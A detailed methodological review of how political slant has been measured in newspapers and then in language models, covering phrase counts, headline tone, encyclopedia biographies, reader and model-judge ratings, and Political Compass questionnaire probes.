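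Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a line for each phrase across individual members of Congress, so they could report a newspaper's score as a vote share. Rozado instead combines all the speeches of each party, which hides the differences between moderates and hardliners. A score of −0.11 does not correspond to any legislator or district.

A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the text could be halfway between the parties or equally unlike both. A researcher can tell these cases apart by reporting the two divergences as well as their difference.

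### Every chat model was closer to the Democrats

All 20 chat models produced text closer to Democrats' speeches than to Republicans'. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones.

Rozado suggests two explanations for the difference between the last two. LeftwingGPT may be more slanted, or Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. People with no interest in politics talk about "health insurance" and "domestic violence", but perhaps less often about a "balanced budget" or the "fiscal year". Rozado calls the second explanation speculative because it is hard to establish what everyday language is.

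If it is right, it affects every model's score. If ordinary American prose used the three phrases above in the same proportions as the model did (0.40, 0.40 and 0.20), it would score −0.11, and so would a model that wrote just like it. A model that scored zero would be using more Republican language than ordinary writers do. Every chat model scored below zero, and part of the reason would be that ordinary prose does too.

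The slanted models give a rough idea of where zero might belong. If the two models were slanted equally far from ordinary English, zero would be midway between their scores, on the Democratic side of Rozado's zero. But nobody has shown that they are equally slanted.

The base models learned to continue text from the web, so their mild lean might reflect how people write there. The additional lean of the chat models would then come from later training. However, base models often ignore instructions and write incoherently, and Rozado notes that this noise could hide a stronger lean. A better test would compare the models' scores with those of people of varied politics who answered the same prompts.

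A misplaced zero matters much less for comparisons between chat models, since it affects all of them in roughly the same way. Rozado's data are therefore stronger evidence for differences in how much Democratic language the models used than for the claim that all of them leaned left.

### Reddit comments before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used phrase counts to study whether ChatGPT had changed how people discuss politics. The phrases came from the 2021 Congressional Record because the 2005 phrases earlier researchers had used were out of date. Democrats' phrases included "gun violence" and "American rescue plan", and Republicans' included "gas prices" and "voter ID laws". "Federal income tax" appears in the published lists for both parties.

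The researchers collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each post and comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), and classified each person by their average score between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Political language might change at that time of year anyway, so the researchers compared the change after that date with the change after the same date in 2021. This design is called difference-in-differences:

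effect = (change after November 30, 2022) − (change after November 30, 2021)

The estimated effect was −0.0030 for liberal authors, +0.0026 for conservative authors, and close to zero for neutral ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made the discussion more polarized. They call the effect substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.035, so the effect is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were all zero, and with so many scores at or near zero, a tiny shift can move a score past those of many comments.

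The estimates also reveal a more serious problem. One can add up the regression's coefficients to get each group's average score in each period, relative to the autumn of 2021:

| Period | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

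After ChatGPT's release, liberal authors' scores changed by only −0.0001 and conservative authors' by −0.0003. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous year, when the two groups moved towards each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found polarization relative to the 2021 pattern, not an absolute divergence.

The 2021 pattern probably comes from how the study classified authors. Suppose someone happened to write "gun violence" once in October 2021 and used no other partisan phrases that year. The study would classify this person as liberal, and the same comment would count towards the liberal average for that autumn. The person's later comments would mostly score zero, so the average would appear to move to the right. This regression to the mean would not affect the comparison around ChatGPT's release in the same way, because those months were long after the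 classification period. The design could therefore show polarization even if ChatGPT had no effect.

The results for less active authors fit this explanation. Their averages came from fewer comments, so chance would have affected their classification more, and the estimated effect was about four times as large for them as for active authors. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the larger effect to less active authors relying more on ChatGPT. One could test the two explanations by classifying authors using only their comments from before September 2021.

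The phrase scores were also almost unrelated to the results of seven machine-learning classifiers run on the same comments. No classifier accounted for more than 0.1% of the variation in the phrase scores. All seven relationships were statistically significant, but even a negligible relationship can be significant in a sample of almost seven million comments.

This study provides little evidence about text written by models, because nobody knows which comments ChatGPT helped to write. The researchers estimated this partly with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector rated nearly three quarters of the comments as more likely to be machine-written than human, although three of the four periods studied ended before ChatGPT's release.

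### Posts by AI agents

In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted phrases in posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. These agents are programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf. Each agent's profile links to its owner's Twitter account, so the researchers could test whether agents reflected their owners' politics.

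They used 47 left-leaning and 51 right-leaning phrases and said their method followed Gentzkow and Shapiro's. But their list includes internet slang, such as "own the libs", which is unlikely to have come from a count of congressional speeches.

Of the 10,659 pairs of agents and owners, only 295 had usable phrase scores for both the agent and the owner. The correlation between the agents' scores and their owners' was 0.087, which was not statistically significant. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could score every pair. The correlation between its scores was slightly lower, at 0.061, but was significant because the sample was 36 times as large.

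The phrase scores also put the agents surprisingly far to the right. The 2,374 agents with a score averaged +0.59 on a scale from −1 to +1, while the judge's average for all agents was almost exactly zero. Part of the difference arises because the judge's average includes many agents that never discussed politics. The phrase list may explain more, because its right-leaning terms include "based", "triggered" and "freedom". On a site full of posts about software, "based" will often come from "based on", and "triggered" can refer to an event starting a program.

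### When the prompt supplies the phrases

A newspaper's choice of topics is part of its slant, but a model usually writes about the topic it is given. One of Rozado's 27 topics was voting rights, and "voting rights" is on his list of Democratic phrases. A model can hardly answer that prompt without using the phrase, whatever policies it recommends.

In the three-phrase example, suppose the model's shares came from 100 uses: 40 of "gun violence", 40 of "minimum wage" and 20 of "southern border". If the researcher adds prompts about immigration, and the answers contain another 80 uses of "southern border", the model's score moves from −0.11 to +0.18. The model now appears to lean Republican, although its answers to the original prompts are the same.

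Wang and colleagues print a comment that shows a similar problem. A Reddit user asked ChatGPT what Republicans should be thinking during a deadlocked vote for Speaker of the House, and posted the answer. ChatGPT suggested that the majority party find a candidate who could unite it, and described concessions its leader could offer the minority. This procedural advice favours neither party's policies, but the comment scored +0.053, about one and a half standard deviations to the right.

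Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring models separately on each topic and comparing them only within topics. They could also use only phrases that are rival names for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", but that would leave them with far fewer phrases.

### Register and age

Chat models tend to write in a careful, impersonal style, whereas members of Congress speak to persuade. A model may avoid the Republican phrase "illegal immigrants" because its developer trained it to be polite, even if it recommends strict border controls. Style could also explain part of the difference between base and chat models, since base models imitate many kinds of web page.

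Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* that congressional phrases can perform badly on another kind of text. They used 1,000 partisan phrases from speeches given in 2015 and 2016 to predict legislators' positions on a left-right scale. For speeches held back from training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the legislators' positions. The researchers then applied the same model to 250 segments of television news, each about 800 words long, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.23 with the ratings of three trained assistants.

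Another word-based method, which compared segments from the cable channels with the language of the broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC, did much better. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.82. Counting words can therefore work for television news when the reference text is also television news. For chatbots, policy briefings by organisations whose politics are known might be a closer reference than floor speeches.

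Age could also explain part of the failure, because the television segments came from 2013 to 2025. Rozado combined 13 years of speeches, which obscures phrases that changed sides during that time. A list from a single recent year would be more current but would need regular updates. If the list changes between two tests, the old model's text must be rescored with the new list, or the change in the list could look like a change in the models.

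### Sparse counts

Most short texts contain few or no partisan phrases. The median comment in the Reddit data was 21 words long. A phrase count cannot score a text with no listed phrases, and a text with only one can get an extreme score. In the three-phrase example, an answer whose only listed phrase is "gun violence" scores −0.30, and one whose only listed phrase is "southern border" scores +0.52.

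Rozado largely avoided this by combining thousands of texts from each model. But each model wrote only 30 answers on any single topic, and those answers probably repeat many of the same phrases.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy's small-sample corrections would help with sparse counts, but not with the other problems described here. Their penalised estimator would keep chance differences between the parties out of the phrase list, and their leave-out estimator could measure how well a reader could tell from a single phrase which of two models wrote it.

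Neither correction helps when a text contains no partisan phrases. They might also change scores like Rozado's very little, because a small sample inflates both divergences and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the model in the example wrote many answers with one phrase each, their average score would be about −0.10, close to the −0.11 for the full text. The individual scores would still vary widely, and reducing that variation requires more text.

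### Answers that give both sides, or neither

Presenting both sides pulls a phrase score towards zero, as it does with citations, even if the answer then endorses one side in plain language. A phrase also counts towards the party that favours it when the text repeats it only to reject it, as in newspapers.

Refusals can also hide slant. Suppose a model argues for gun control when asked but declines to argue against it. If the refusal contains no partisan phrases, it does not affect the score. If it repeats the user's request, it may even add phrases used by the side the model declined to argue for. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately.

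A model can also write text that favors one side without using any of that side's typical phrases. For example, an answer could recommend higher taxes on large inheritances and list only the benefits without using the phrase "estate tax". A developer who knew which phrases a test used could train a model to avoid them, which would improve the model's score without changing its arguments.

An experiment suggests that such changes might not make much difference to readers. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini replaced words in opinion articles from MSNBC, a liberal channel, with words meant to appeal to conservatives. Conservative readers did not judge the new versions differently from the originals. When a later intervention changed how the articles framed the issue, readers found them less biased and more trustworthy. A phrase count could show a large change after the word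 replacement, which readers did not notice, and might miss much of the change in framing.

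## Measuring tone, the arguments presented, and readers' judgements

Counts of citations and phrases miss much of what readers notice, including how a text frames an issue. Researchers who study the press have therefore also measured the tone of articles, how much coverage a subject gets, and how readers rate the articles. Each now has a rough counterpart for language models.

### The tone of headlines

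When the US government publishes an unemployment rate, every newspaper has the same number to report. Suppose the rate falls from 5.6% to 5.5%. One headline might be "Jobless rate drops" and another "Hiring still weak". In an October 2004 paper, John Lott and Kevin Hassett of the American Enterprise Institute used this kind of choice to measure slant. They coded the tone of headlines about four statistics (GDP, unemployment, retail sales and orders for durable goods) and tested whether it depended on the president's party once they had adjusted for the figures. In simplified form, they estimated

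tone of headline = *a* + *b* × (economic figures) + *c* × (Republican president) + error

where the last variable is 1 under a Republican and 0 under a Democrat. If *c* is negative, the same figures get gloomier headlines under Republicans.

LeCompte's *A Republican Risk Premium?* summarises results for 389 newspapers between January 1991 and May 2004. Republican presidents received 20–30% less positive coverage than Democrats, and no newspaper favoured Republicans. For ten leading newspapers, whose headlines went back to 1985, the gap was 20–40%. The New York Times and the Washington Post were among the most slanted, according to City Journal's *Spinning the Economy Down*.

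This method can detect slant in a headline that cites nobody and contains no partisan phrase. It also compares headlines against economic figures, which don't depend on what members of Congress say. But coders have to decide which headlines are positive, and their own politics could affect how they classify ambiguous ones.

A bigger problem is that Bill Clinton was the only Democratic president between 1985 and 2004. The comparison therefore cannot separate a preference for Democrats from a preference for Clinton, or from anything else about the 1990s that made journalists report a given number more positively.

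Later evidence is mixed. LSE's *The American mainstream news media may be more biased than we think* (2019) describes a study that compared periods of equivalent economic performance. Under Democratic presidents, coverage of unemployment was about 12% more favourable and coverage of inflation 18% more favourable. However, Hertie School's *How biased are the media really?* reports that Kayser and Peress (2021) found that newspapers in 16 developed democracies covered the economy "with reasonable fidelity". The only notable exception was that bad results got more coverage than good ones.

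### Two biographies of the same politician

Researchers can judge a text's tone by comparing it with another text about the same subject, since most political subjects have no official figure to judge it against. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) does this with biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model writes the articles, and the company offers the site as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos collected biographies of 1,162 politicians in February 2026 and of 1,614, including the original 1,162, that November.

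They split each biography into sentences and scored them with Political DEBATE, a language model trained to estimate whether one statement follows from another. For each sentence, it gave one probability that "the author of this text supports conservatives" and another that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the difference between the two averages:

lean = (mean probability of supporting conservatives) − (mean probability of supporting liberals)

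lean shift = (lean on Grokipedia) − (lean on Wikipedia)

For example, Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law in 2019 that banned abortion once a doctor can detect a fetal heartbeat. Wikipedia's sentence reports this plainly and gets a 0.000005 probability of supporting conservatives. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and gets a probability of 0.9999996. DeWine's full biography has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126 to the right, which equals the average for Republicans.

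| February 2026 | 572 Republicans | 590 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies further right on Grokipedia | 89% | 53% |
| Average lean shift | +0.126 | +0.001 |
| Change in mean probability of supporting conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in mean probability of supporting liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |

The average for Democrats is close to zero because their biographies contain both more conservative-sounding and more liberal-sounding material, and the two changes cancel out. In November, the average shifts for the same people were almost unchanged, at +0.125 and 0.000, even though xAI had apparently rewritten part of the encyclopedia in March.

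These averages could suggest that Grokipedia favours Republicans. To test this, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score that places members of Congress from left (negative) to right (positive) using their votes. For the 1,022 politicians with a score, a straight line gave

lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × (DW-NOMINATE score)

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.30, the position of a fairly moderate Democrat. Democrats further left tend to move left on Grokipedia, and everyone else tends to move right. A Republican at +0.50 would move right by 0.18. On both encyclopedias, the biographies of more conservative politicians read as more conservative, but this relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party.

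They also checked whether Grokipedia was especially favorable to politicians whom Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had supported. Among Republicans in contested races, the shift was 0.172 for the 27 in races where Musk's political action committee spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 others. The difference was not statistically significant.

A classifier can score every sentence, including the many that contain no partisan phrase. In 2025, Rozado scored the sentiment of chat models' texts about politicians but had no matching human text about each person. This study uses Wikipedia for that comparison. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing a position. "A longstanding pro-life advocate" is an accurate description of DeWine, although "pro-life" is his own side's term. Grokipedia's steeper slope could therefore arise partly because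 more of its sentences describe what politicians believe. The study shows convincingly that the two encyclopedias write differently about partisans, but it is weaker evidence that Grokipedia takes their side.

The classifier may also lean politically. An error that affected both encyclopedias equally would cancel out in the lean shift, but one triggered by Grokipedia's style would not. As a check, Koch and Posztos counted partisan phrases from Congress. Republicans' phrases were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but biographies of Democrats showed no significant difference. This supports the main asymmetry without relying on a language model.

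### How much coverage bad news gets

A newspaper can also help a president by leaving bad news out. This is hard for readers to detect, because when they see no story about unemployment, they can't tell whether nothing happened or the paper ignored it. *Partisan Bias in Economic News* (Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder, 2010) looked for this slant in about 100 American newspapers from 1996 to 2005.

They searched electronic archives for stories about unemployment, inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit. A computer did the counting, so no coder had to judge whether a story was positive. To allow for newspapers' different sizes, they divided each count by the number of stories containing the word "and", which is nearly all of them. For each newspaper, they then estimated

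δ = (extra coverage per point of unemployment under a Democrat) − (extra coverage per point under a Republican)

Suppose that each additional point of unemployment raises the share of a newspaper's stories about unemployment by 0.2 percentage points under a Democratic president and by 0.5 under a Republican. Then δ, the first figure minus the second, is −0.3, and bad news gets less attention when a Democrat is in office. The estimates of δ ranged from −0.87 for the Fresno Bee to +0.46 for the Bismarck Tribune. The estimate for the New York Times was close to zero, at −0.075.

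The study period included only one president from each party, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. Larcinese and colleagues point out that other events could have crowded out economic news under one of them. They therefore tested whether δ differed between newspapers that usually endorsed Democrats and those that usually endorsed Republicans, rather than treating it as a measure of absolute slant. A war that pushed unemployment off every front page would not affect that comparison.

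When unemployment rose by one point, strongly pro-Republican newspapers published about 10% more stories on it under Clinton than under Bush, while strongly pro-Democratic newspapers published about 7% fewer. Readers' politics did not explain this pattern but did help explain coverage of the budget deficit. Coverage of inflation showed no partisan pattern. The unemployment result suggests that owners and editors matter more for this form of slant than for the phrases Gentzkow and Shapiro studied.

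The researchers found a similar pattern at the Los Angeles Times. Before 1965, the paper gave more coverage to high unemployment and inflation under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. This difference disappeared after 1965. Otis Chandler, who became publisher in 1960, had wanted to move the paper away from its reputation for favouring Republicans.

The keyword searches also introduce some error. In one check of 229 stories found by the search for unemployment, 26 were irrelevant, and almost half of those were about unemployment abroad. But these mistakes should bias the comparison only if they vary with both the president's party and the newspaper's endorsements.

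### Which side's arguments an answer includes

Slant in a chatbot's answers can be measured by which arguments they include, since users usually choose the subject. In June 2026, the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Answers were limited to 30 words, and personalisation was off. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

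| Model (June 2026) | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya leaned left even though Gab, a right-wing social media company, says it built the model on conservative principles. With 30 questions, each answer accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by only three answers in the left-only column.

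Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models, but they were balanced in different ways. Both score 7 points when the right-only share is subtracted from the left-only share. Gemini presented both sides almost every time, while Grok usually took one side and varied which one. A single net score would hide how often Grok's users read a one-sided answer.

This kind of count can detect a one-sided answer written in neutral language with no citations. For example, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both produced arguments against the death penalty, and such arguments need not contain any of the phrases that members of Congress favour. But the result depends on what the coder considers left or right. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. The Post coded "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would probably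 reject it.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection and reports a rerun of the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its author first used the Post's instructions, including the word limit and the request for ninth-grade-level writing, and got similar results. He then removed the word limit, and later the rest of the instructions. Finally, he kept only the questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

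| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's percentages are a poor guide to what people see when they use ChatGPT without these instructions. But the test still has some value. Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words in 93% of its answers, so the word limit left room for balance. The models had to leave material out to meet the limit, and they differed in what they kept.

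An answer can also include both sides and still favor one. In the rerun, model judges therefore scored the answers to the remaining questions again, this time for any preference between the two sides. GPT-5.5 had included both sides in 81.1% of these answers, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. Claude had included both sides in all of its answers, and 29.5% showed at least some preference for the left. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers were moderate, and the judges classed only 10.5% of its answers as solidly left.

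Even this stricter scoring depends on how the questions are worded. One of the Post's questions asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or academic freedom should prevail. This wording treated academic freedom as the left's position, but many conservatives would say they support it, so a model that defends it may not be rejecting their position.

Counting whether an answer gives both sides can also reward false balance. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a news analysis system, treats the even-handed presentation of plainly unequal views as a form of framing bias, one that is hard to spot because it looks neutral. On the question about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's method counts this answer as balanced. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning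 position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so including it could make an answer worse.

### Readers' ratings of the news

A researcher can let readers decide what counts as slant. For *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) collected 803,146 articles that 13 leading news outlets and two political blogs published in 2013. They used software to identify the 14% about American politics. From these they sampled 10,502 articles, choosing popular ones more often to reflect what people read, and had 749 people recruited online rate them.

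Raters judged how positive or negative each article was towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. The five possible answers ran from −1 (very positive) to +1 (very negative) for Democrats, and from +1 (very positive) to −1 (very negative) for Republicans. The article's score was the average of the two ratings. An article that was somewhat negative towards Democrats (+0.5) and neutral towards Republicans (0) would score +0.25, slightly to the right.

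Two people rated each article, and only one of them could see which outlet had published it. Their ratings were similar, but Budak and colleagues based their main results on the ratings from people who could not see the outlet's name. Ratings were uncorrelated with the raters' own party.

The outlets fell in a mostly familiar order, but the distances between them were small. The New York Times scored −0.05 and Fox News +0.11, a gap of 0.16. Moving one answer by one step changes an article's score by more than that, 0.25. The blogs Daily Kos and Breitbart were further apart, at −0.24 and +0.17. The Wall Street Journal scored as relatively conservative, whereas Groseclose and Milyo had found its news pages more liberal than the average Democrat in Congress. Opinion pieces, which they excluded, may explain part of that difference.

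Most political articles cite no policy groups and contain little partisan language. Human readers could score these articles too, and they rated most of them neutral. In the New York Times, about 70% of news articles were neutral, 20% leaned left and 10% leaned right. A measure that relies on the minority of articles with partisan phrases could therefore overstate how partisan the news is.

Readers' judgements also showed that nearly all the outlets were negative, on average, about both parties. Conservative outlets treated Republicans about as well as centrist outlets did but criticised Democrats more, and liberal outlets did the reverse. Phrase counts and the choice of sources would not show this difference directly.

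However, the questions limited what raters could report. An article might argue for a higher minimum wage without reflecting well or badly on either party, and a careful rater would call it neutral. Some events also favour one side however fairly an outlet reports them. In both the New York Times and Fox News, coverage of Democratic scandals leaned further right than coverage of any other topic, because reports of a Democrat's misconduct usually reflect badly on Democrats.

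### Readers' ratings of chatbots

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a similar study of language models in 2025. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 judgements of the answers, or about 18 each. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the study for Stanford's business school.

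Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* explains that the respondents compared pairs of anonymous answers from different models. Comparing two answers on the same topic holds the reader and the subject constant, so someone who sees slant everywhere and someone who rarely sees it can still agree on which answer is further left.

A standard way to turn such choices into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a number θ and assumes that

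probability that readers judge A further left than B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ_A − θ_B)])

If θ is 1 higher for A than for B, 73% of readers should choose A. Adding the same amount to both values of θ doesn't change that percentage, so comparisons alone can rank answers but cannot show where neutral lies. Westwood and colleagues therefore also asked respondents whether an answer was slanted and, if so, which way, and averaged the replies for each model, as Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*.

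On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller left slant in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Respondents' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Both Democrats and Republicans rated the models from Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning.

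The researchers repeated the survey with models available in late summer 2025, and this time respondents rated Grok furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five main models, while Republicans saw more slant in every model than Democrats or independents did. All three groups gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted, although each party rated answers that leaned its own way higher than the other party did.

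One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. Readers can notice such omissions without finding a partisan phrase or a source in the answer.

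However, the readers' politics affect the score. Suppose Republicans rate a model at −0.4 and Democrats rate it at −0.1. A sample with equal numbers of each would give −0.25, and one with three Democrats for every Republican would give −0.175. Politics had no such effect in the news study by Budak and colleagues, perhaps because those raters judged how an article treated each party. Respondents in the chatbot study judged answers to questions about values, and people may find it harder to see slant in an answer they agree with. The score could also change if public opinion shifted, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

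In another arm of the experiment, the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents, especially Republicans, saw less slant in these answers. They also rated the answers as better, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. On the death penalty, a Google model's answer now included strong arguments for both sides and a statement that states remain divided.

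The neutral answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often, so it is unclear how much respondents were reacting to better arguments and how much to a more hesitant tone. A model that added "this is a complex issue" to an otherwise unchanged answer might seem more neutral. A researcher could separate the two effects by varying the hedging and the arguments independently.

Hall acknowledges that people may see an accurate answer as slanted and a false one as neutral. The 30 topics mostly involve conflicts of values, which limits this problem but also means the scores may not apply to questions of fact. He and his colleagues planned to test such questions, and he thought a model might strike people as biased if it simply claimed to be giving the facts.

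### Replacing readers with model judges

Large surveys are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so many studies use a language model as the judge instead. Hall said in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. He also reported from the late-summer survey that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of Americans who read the same text.

Newer judges can do well on a narrower task. In the rerun of the Washington Post test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol applied the Post's categories to the Post's own 180 answers and matched the reporter on 178. But identifying which arguments are present in answers of 30 words or fewer, as this test required, is much easier than judging how slanted a long answer will seem to the public.

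The judges also agreed less on longer answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for the rerun and agreed with about 85% of them. Most of the disagreements involved answers written without the word limit. Claude was more likely to record "both sides" when one of these answers mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little weight, so using it as the only judge would have made the tested models look more balanced.

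Claude was the stricter judge in a different test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares how Claude and a GPT model graded pairs of answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. When both sides received help but one answer had more depth, better evidence or a clearer structure, Claude tended to mark the pair as uneven, apparently because it gave more weight than the GPT model to whether the answers were equally good. Both judges had the same written instructions, so the instructions did not fully determine what counted as bias.

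The rerun's author used a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review the cases where Claude had been more lenient, and it agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 90.2% of them. He also checked 20 himself and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini on 19. These checks make a careless error unlikely, but the models could still share a political lean. To detect a shared lean, people of different parties would have to score the same answers.

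## Political questionnaires and voting records as tests of models

In a questionnaire test, the researcher decides in advance which side each permitted answer favours, so nobody has to judge how slanted a passage of text is. Researchers have tested chat models this way since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most often with the Political Compass Test, a public online quiz.

### How a questionnaire probe works

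The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, one of which is "The rich are too highly taxed." The respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

A prompt for a language model usually contains a question such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition?", then the statement and the four answers. Many researchers add an instruction that forces a choice, such as "You have to pick one of the four options." The model replies in text, so the researcher needs a rule for matching the reply to one of the four answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used a program that accepted replies such as "3) Agree" and rejected those beginning "I'm sorry".

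Each answer adds points to an economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), or to a social axis, which runs from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The statement about taxing the rich counts only on the economic axis:

| Answer | Economic points |
|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −7 |
| Disagree | −5 |
| Agree | 0 |
| Strongly agree | +1 |

The final scores are

economic score = (sum of economic points) / 8 + 0.38

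social score = (sum of social points) / 19.5 + 2.41

A model that switches from "disagree" to "agree" on this statement therefore moves 5/8, or about 0.6 points, to the right.

Agreement counts as the authoritarian answer for 31 of the 43 statements scored on the social axis. Answering "agree" to all 62 statements in the questionnaire would give a score of +2.4 on that axis, and answering "disagree" to all of them would give −2.4, so a model that tends to disagree with whatever it is shown will look libertarian.

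### Early tests of ChatGPT

In 2023, Fabio Motoki and two colleagues ran the test on ChatGPT 100 times, shuffling the statements each time. For each statement, they asked ChatGPT for its own choice, then for the choice of an average Democrat, and then for that of an average Republican. ChatGPT's own average answers correlated at 0.96 with those it gave for a Democrat and at −0.12 with those it gave for a Republican. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic bias to the left.

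No Democrats or Republicans took the test, so this design compares the model only with its own portrayals of them. In AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the team had tested text-davinci-003, an older model than the ones people were using in ChatGPT. They then asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements without forcing a choice. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and answered only five directly, while GPT-3.5 declined on 33 and answered 24. When Narayanan and Kapoor made the models pick an option, both answered directly about 80% of the time.

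They also reported that when Colin Fraser changed the prompt to ask for the Republican's answer before the Democrat's, the model's own choices matched the Republican's most of the time. A correlation of 0.96 is poor evidence about the model's politics if swapping the order of the parties can reverse the result.

Röttger and colleagues tested these weaknesses more systematically in January 2024, with ten models. When they listed the four answers but did not require a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies their program had rejected. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Six were outright refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often replaces a balanced answer with a one-sided one.

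The wording used to force a choice also mattered. Some versions of the prompt added "or I will lose my job", and the most extreme one added that the user's grandmother would die. These threats made one version of GPT-3.5 more likely to choose but made the Llama 2 models stop answering. GPT-4 hardly ever chose under any of the instructions, although Narayanan and Kapoor had got ChatGPT's GPT-4 to choose with a different prompt.

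Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten ways for the two models that had complied most. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. The distance between those two results is greater than the distance the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so the wording affected the size of the measured slant much more than its direction.

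Finally, the researchers dropped the four options and asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5's usual position changed on 19 statements and Mistral 7B's on 23, in every case from agreement to disagreement. Röttger and colleagues describe the overall shift as towards the economic right and libertarianism. But because of how the test counts disagreement, the libertarian shift could come from a greater tendency to disagree with any statement.

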